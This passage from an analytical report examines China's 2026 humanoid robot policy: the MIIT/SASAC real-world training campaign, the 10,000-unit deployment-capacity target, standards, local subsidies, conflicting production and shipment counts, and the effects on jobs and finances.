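MERICS falls between the two. It sees a Chinese lead in manufacturing and a weakness in software and the most precise parts, and it thinks the lead could eventually outweigh the weakness. It draws a comparison with electric cars, which many state-backed companies learned to build cheaply before catching up on quality. The comparison is limited because early electric cars, though expensive and short-ranged, already did what buyers wanted, whereas most humanoids cannot yet do the work that would justify buying them. China Policy's *real-world training drive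 targets mass robot deployment*, a note on the June 2026 training campaign, likewise names scarce real-world data and unproven commercial viability as the two main barriers.

MERICS also mentions artificial general intelligence as a possible reason for Chinese policymakers' interest in embodied AI, citing the CSET paper *China's Embodied AI: A Path to AGI* among other sources. The Outline offers modest support for this, since it mentions embodied AI and general AI in the same sentence, but it does not state that one leads to the other.

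### The argument over jobs

In the break-even calculation, the employer recovers the robot's price from a worker's wages. A robot that fills a post nobody wants benefits the employer without taking anyone's job, but if it replaces someone, the saving is that person's income. The planners chose the easier case, calling in Box 10, on AI Plus, for embodied AI in sectors with labour shortages or dangerous working conditions. The passage does not prohibit other uses, and a factory owner who can halve the wage bill has little reason to wait for a shortage.

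MERICS considers the official optimism risky. An article on the NDRC's website in August 2025 presented AI as "empowerment" rather than "substitution", but several Chinese and foreign studies conclude that AI will destroy jobs in China faster than it creates them. MERICS also cites estimates that robots could replace at least 70 percent of manufacturing jobs. It doesn't say when, and the number is hard to reconcile with humanoids that do half a worker's job in small trials. For the next few years, conventional automation is probably a larger threat to factory workers than humanoids. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about 23 times its humanoid output the following year.

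China's nearly 300 million migrant workers are the most exposed, and many of them have insecure jobs and little social insurance. Youth unemployment is also high, at around 17 percent. Yet the AI industry reports a shortage of five million skilled people, and laid-off assembly workers cannot easily fill those jobs.

The Outline addresses the problem in its employment chapter. It promises a survey mechanism to track AI's effect on employment, job-transfer training, and support for keeping people in work. It also calls for assessing how major policies affect employment, which could in principle include robot subsidies. However, the target of keeping urban unemployment below 5.5 percent is expected, not binding. MERICS doubts that Xi's government will build a larger welfare state. Without one, displaced workers would have to rely mainly on retraining. The Outline lets local authorities pay for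 that training partly from unemployment insurance funds, to which many migrant workers have never contributed.

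## June to December 2026: putting the plan into practice

In June 2026 MIIT and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees companies owned by the central government, launched a campaign to use humanoids and other robots in real workplaces. Ten provinces and cities and a group of centrally owned companies had less than six months to show results. By then Chinese factories were building humanoids several times faster than in 2025, but there is much less evidence that the robots do useful work.

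### The training campaign

Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026) dates the campaign's launch to 3 June, and the notice became public on 9 June. The campaign's Chinese name, 实景实训, means roughly "practical training in real settings". The robots practise in working factories, warehouses, shops and hospitals instead of in mock-ups at training grounds.

According to China Policy, Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan each had to select at least 20 sites, and each participating state company had to select at least ten. A province's sites must cover at least two of three fields: industry, services, and specialised work such as emergency response. A site can be as small as a single workstation, which is an example in Shanghai's application template. The template also includes an instruction to change the workplace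 as little as possible. Success in a factory rebuilt around a robot would be weak evidence that the robot could work elsewhere.

MIIT's technology department explained the campaign's six tasks in a commentary on 12 June:

1. Provinces and state companies open real workplaces, because robots have had too few realistic and varied places to practise.
2. At each site, the user and a robot maker or service provider form a consortium with suppliers and research institutes. They agree on what the robot will do, who owns the intellectual property and how to share the benefits.
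3. The consortium teaches the robot practical skills and collects data that other sites can reuse. MIIT describes this as a move from "kung fu mode" to "work mode".
4. The user or an outside body tests the robot's success rate, efficiency, safety, reliability and economic viability. Provinces and state companies then install the systems that pass at similar sites.
5. Governments and companies provide standards, trained staff, finance and a system for tracking each robot over its lifetime.
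6. Participants write up what worked so that others can copy it.

The two agencies also encourage "humanoid robot as a service", in which a customer leases a robot or pays for what it does. If the robot turns out to be slow, the maker or leasing company bears much of the loss. This arrangement and trials of robot insurance give some concrete form to the risk sharing that the Central Committee left undefined in October 2025.

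According to Xinhua's Chinese report of the notice, provincial industry departments and the state companies are to support the work through special funds and awards. MIIT and SASAC promise successful participants preferential treatment in later policies, standards and projects. This gives officials a reason both to take part and to describe their own trials favourably.

Work plans were due by 30 June and final reports by 30 November. As of 6 December, MIIT and SASAC did not appear to have published any results. On that day Xinhua's *Out of the lab! 100+ teams test robots in 13 real-world tasks* (2026) covered a large robot trial in Ma'anshan, Anhui, but the trial was a contest, and Anhui is not one of the ten provinces.

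### Ten thousand robots, or the capacity for them

MIIT and SASAC set three goals for the end of 2026. Humanoids and other key products should be in regular use in some representative scenarios, and participants should develop more than 100 high-value scenarios. The third goal is to help create the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand units (带动形成万台级规模落地能力).

Much English coverage reported this capacity as robots in actual use. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) reported a goal of more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use, Trivium China wrote of deploying 10,000 robots, and Tian, in *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI into industry*, described support for deploying 10,000 units. Science and Technology Daily published both versions. Cui's Chinese article, *2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动启动* (2026), kept the capacity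 wording, while Tang's English article, *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence* (2026), described a "commercial rollout of 10,000 humanoid robots".

China could meet its target without having 10,000 robots in use, because the target is for the capacity to deploy them. Even if customers ordered only 2,000, China would meet it as long as its factories, installers and software could handle 10,000. Some Chinese experts do expect real orders. Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute, told Economic Information Daily that deployment on this scale would quickly raise demand for robots and parts.

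### One sample task: plugging in battery connectors

The provinces and state companies submitted their plans on an official form, which includes a sample entry. In the sample, workers at the end of a battery-pack production line plug in test connectors that carry several hundred volts. They risk electric arcs, and conventional automation is difficult because the factory makes many types of pack in small batches. The entry sets these requirements for a robot:

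- recognise sockets, cables and plugs with at least 98 percent accuracy
- position the connector to within 0.5 millimetres and 0.5 degrees
- finish each cycle within 15 seconds
- succeed at least 99 percent of the time

These figures are requirements for an unnamed factory, not results. At 15 seconds a cycle, a robot makes 240 attempts an hour, so a 99 percent success rate allows up to 2.4 failures an hour, or about 19 in an eight-hour shift. Ten robots, the number planned in the sample, could together fail 24 times an hour. A failure matters little if the robot notices it and tries again. If a technician has to step in each time, the factory loses much of the saving and sends a person back to the high-voltage plug.

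The recognition requirement is looser than the success requirement. At 98 percent accuracy, a robot that makes one identification per cycle would get about 4.8 wrong an hour, twice the number of failures allowed. It would have to catch at least half of those errors itself, perhaps by taking a second look before pushing the plug in.

Companies have already tried similar tasks. In December 2025 a robot from the start-up Spirit AI tested battery packs at a plant owned by CATL, a large battery maker, according to Caixin (2026).

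The form's instructions make it harder for provinces to inflate their scenario counts. Provinces must avoid vague titles such as "industrial production-line training", and near-identical scenarios from different users count as one. The deployment total is looser, because it includes four-legged robots as well as humanoids.

By October, companies were testing or using embodied AI products in more than 300 priority scenarios under the campaign. Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, gave this figure at a press conference (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). Ten robots per scenario, as in the sample, would make about 3,000 in total, while reaching 10,000 would take an average of about 33 per scenario. Wei did not say how many of the 300 scenarios were in regular operation.

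### State companies as early customers

SASAC had begun organising the state companies before the campaign. Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026) reported that the companies formed an embodied AI consortium with private companies, universities and research institutes in February 2026. The consortium's five priorities are valuable scenarios, good datasets, core technologies, coordination across the industry, and links with finance. The state companies also have an open-source AI platform, the Huanxin Community, which Unitree has joined. It offers free access to 2,200 Chinese-made computing cards for AI work in general, not only robotics.

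Trivium China considers state demand the campaign's main strength. Robots need experience in the field to improve, but few customers want to try them first, and the government can solve this by providing the first workplaces. Like MERICS, Trivium compares humanoids with China's electric cars. But a state company that must find ten sites may choose tasks that are easy to demonstrate rather than tasks it would pay to have a robot do. Repeat orders after the campaign would be better evidence of demand than the initial deployments.

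### Standards

MIIT has set up a standardisation committee for humanoid robots, which MERICS thinks may force some companies out of the crowded market. On 25 August the ministry published a draft guideline for a national system of standards and invited comments until 23 September. The ministry wants at least 100 key standards by 2028 and more than 200 companies applying them, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

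The draft covers methods for grading what a humanoid can do, which could save factories from having to test every machine themselves. The ministry also proposes a unique identifier for every robot, which could help investigators trace a machine after an accident. Other standards would cover ethics, connections between parts, and performance in industrial settings, where dust and reflections can interfere with a robot's sensors.

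The guideline was not final by 19 October, when Wei said that MIIT still planned to release the 2026 edition. The campaign's participants had to test and report on their robots before a common grading system existed. Unless they used the same methods, a 99 percent success rate in one province may not be comparable to 99 percent in another.

### City targets and subsidies

Shanghai has the most ambitious deployment target. It aims to have 100,000 humanoids in its factories by the end of 2030, according to Xinhua's *Embodied intelligence gains traction in factories, homes and stores* (2026). MIIT expects the whole country to produce the same number in 2026, for all uses.

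Beijing's new plan for 2026 to 2028 focuses on the supply side. By 2028 the city wants at least five world-class humanoid makers and ten that lead within China, according to Gasgoo's *Beijing Issues Three-Year Action Plan Focusing on Embodied AI Robotics Development* (2026). It also wants at least ten shared manufacturing platforms, which would cut the wait for a sample part after a design change to one or two days. The plan calls for robots to be used in at least 50 benchmark scenarios: 20 in industry, 20 in services and ten in specialised fields. The city's draft plan for 2025 to 2027 aimed for more than 10,000 mass-produced robots and 100 large-scale applications by 2027.

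Under two of the new targets, Beijing, Tianjin and the surrounding province of Hebei should have a quarter of national production capacity and source more than 60 percent of key components locally. If other regions set similar targets, they could duplicate one another's parts factories, which the NDRC meant to discourage with its warnings about crowding.

Minhang, a district of Shanghai, shows how much local support a single company can get. Under terms issued in February 2026, the district pays up to 30 percent of research and development costs for components such as joints, sensors and robot chips, with a maximum of 30 million yuan. A company would have to spend at least 100 million yuan on research to receive the full amount, so it still carries most of the risk. It must own the intellectual property and have brought the product to market. Minhang also covers up to 30 percent of computing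 costs for major technical work, with a maximum of 5 million yuan a year. Buyers can get support for new products that they adapt and put to use, but only if they buy from an unaffiliated company, which stops robot makers from collecting subsidies by selling to their own affiliates.

### How many robots China makes, and who buys them

Published counts of humanoid robots mix production with shipments. MERICS presents its 2025 figure of 12,800 as production but cites an article about shipments. Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) reports 14,400 shipped, and Economic Information Daily reports about 17,000. The research firm Omdia, cited by Fortune (2026), counted just over 13,000 worldwide, fewer than Xinhua's figure for China alone. The sources probably differ in which machines they count as humanoids.

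Xinhua's *China's embodied AI enters critical phase for large-scale application* (2026) takes its 2026 figure from a report released at the World Robot Conference in August. The other official figures come from Wei.

| Period | Humanoids | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12,800 | Production in China | MERICS |
| 2025 | 14,400 | Chinese shipments | Xinhua |
| 2025 | About 17,000 | Chinese shipments | Economic Information Daily |
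| 2025 | Over 13,000 | Worldwide shipments | Omdia, in Fortune |
| First half of 2026 | Over 40,000 | Chinese shipments, 97 percent of the world total | Xinhua |
| To the end of June 2026 | Over 40,000 | Production in China | MIIT, in Zhang |
| All of 2026 | About 28,000 | Morgan Stanley's forecast of Chinese sales | Fortune |
| All of 2026 | Over 100,000 | Production MIIT expects in China | Zhang |

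Even with these differences, growth is very fast. China shipped more than twice as many humanoids in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025 on the highest count, and passed Morgan Stanley's full-year forecast by the end of June. To reach 100,000, factories would have to build roughly 60,000 in the second half.

Under Caixin's stricter test for deployment, a robot has to operate on its own and meet the customer's requirements for reliability and return on investment. Neither Wei's figures nor the conference report's shipment count shows how many robots pass this test.

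Many buyers want humanoids for other purposes. MERICS lists training centres and research laboratories as main users, alongside logistics and manufacturing. Robots at training centres count as shipments, but they produce data rather than goods. The Star's *Does China have a robot bubble?* (2025) reports that American AI laboratories, universities and start-ups bought Unitree robots to test their own software, and that Unitree's basic humanoids cost about $6,000. Noetix Robotics has sold thousands of its Bumi robots on the shopping site JD.com since April 2026. Bumi is 98 centimetres tall, chats with children and teaches them to dance.

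Industrial demand is growing too. Tax authorities found that industrial purchases of embodied AI robots more than tripled in the first five months of 2026, though Xinhua's report gives no base figure. Revenue across the embodied AI sector rose by only 22.4 percent over the same months. The revenue figure includes more than humanoids, so the comparison with shipments is rough, but it suggests that cheap robots account for much of the growth in shipments.

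### What companies claim for their robots

RobotEra, a Beijing company, has put humanoids into more than ten logistics centres with China Post and the courier SF Express. Some reach 85 percent of human efficiency, according to Caixin. Liu and Fu's *Humanoid robots sort over 1,000 parcels per hour* (2026) also features RobotEra. The rate in the title works out to about one parcel every 3.6 seconds if a single robot does all the sorting.

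The 85 percent figure is well above the UBTech founder's estimate of half for humanoids in factories. Both could be right, since picking parcels off a conveyor belt allows more error than assembling parts, but both come from people who sell robots.

Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) has more detailed company figures. At an electronics manufacturer, a G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours, or one every 12.6 seconds, without an error. If that shift was typical, the true error rate is probably below about 0.13 percent, far better than the battery sample requires. But a company will naturally choose a good trial to publicise. On a seat-belt line, a G2 cut the time for tapping a hole from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9, though an average would be more useful for estimating output.

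Aitu, which makes sewing robots, reports a 97 percent success rate at separating pieces of one type of fabric for one product category. The company expects its robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, says humanoids are "still at the learning stage" and cannot run a whole production process without people.

*China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (bdnews24, 2026) reports that other executives agree the robots have trouble when work departs from a programmed routine. Independent measurements would be stronger evidence than either the claims or the doubts. The campaign's fourth task calls for tests by users or outside bodies, so if MIIT publishes detailed final reports, they could supply the first large set of such measurements.

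### Public money and the price war

MERICS's *Domestic obstacles, global opportunities*, published in July 2026, examines what could hold back the 15th Five-Year Plan as a whole. It does not analyse robots separately, but its findings on local finances matter for the campaign. Local governments account for more than 85 percent of spending in China's main public budget and more than 90 percent of that budget's spending on industry, so they pay for most industrial policy. Many are heavily in debt. Official local debt was 48 trillion yuan in 2024, and estimates for off-budget financing companies add another 90 to 110 trillion, which would put the total above China's GDP. Shanghai can probably afford its robot subsidies, but poorer places that copy them may struggle.

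Customers are also under financial pressure. Industrial companies' annual operating profits fell from 9.2 trillion yuan in 2021 to 7.2 trillion in 2025, when almost a quarter of the companies lost money. MERICS worries mainly about their research budgets, but factories with falling profits also have less to spend on experimental robots. Private companies' investment fell by 8.5 percent in June 2026, while state-owned companies had raised theirs by 7.1 percent in the first quarter, so state-owned companies are more likely to be early buyers. MERICS also sees advantages for the government, including strong exports and continued access to many foreign technologies.

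Robot makers have started competing hard on price. MERICS described a price war among humanoid companies in April, and in June Caixin found prices falling quickly for semi-humanoid and entertainment robots, which are easier to make. Some in the industry fear that the leaders will sell cheaply until weaker rivals leave and then raise prices. Caixin reported that consolidation may still be two or three years away. Xinhua counted more than 140 makers in September 2026, compared with the NDRC's figure of more than 150 in November 2025, but the small difference could come from how each defined a maker, so it does not show that consolidation has begun.

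The largest companies have some room to cut prices. Unitree told Fortune that it made a profit of more than 278 million yuan on revenue of 1.7 billion in 2025, a margin of about 16 percent. A start-up selling far fewer of a similar robot probably has higher costs per machine and would find it harder to match Unitree's prices for long.
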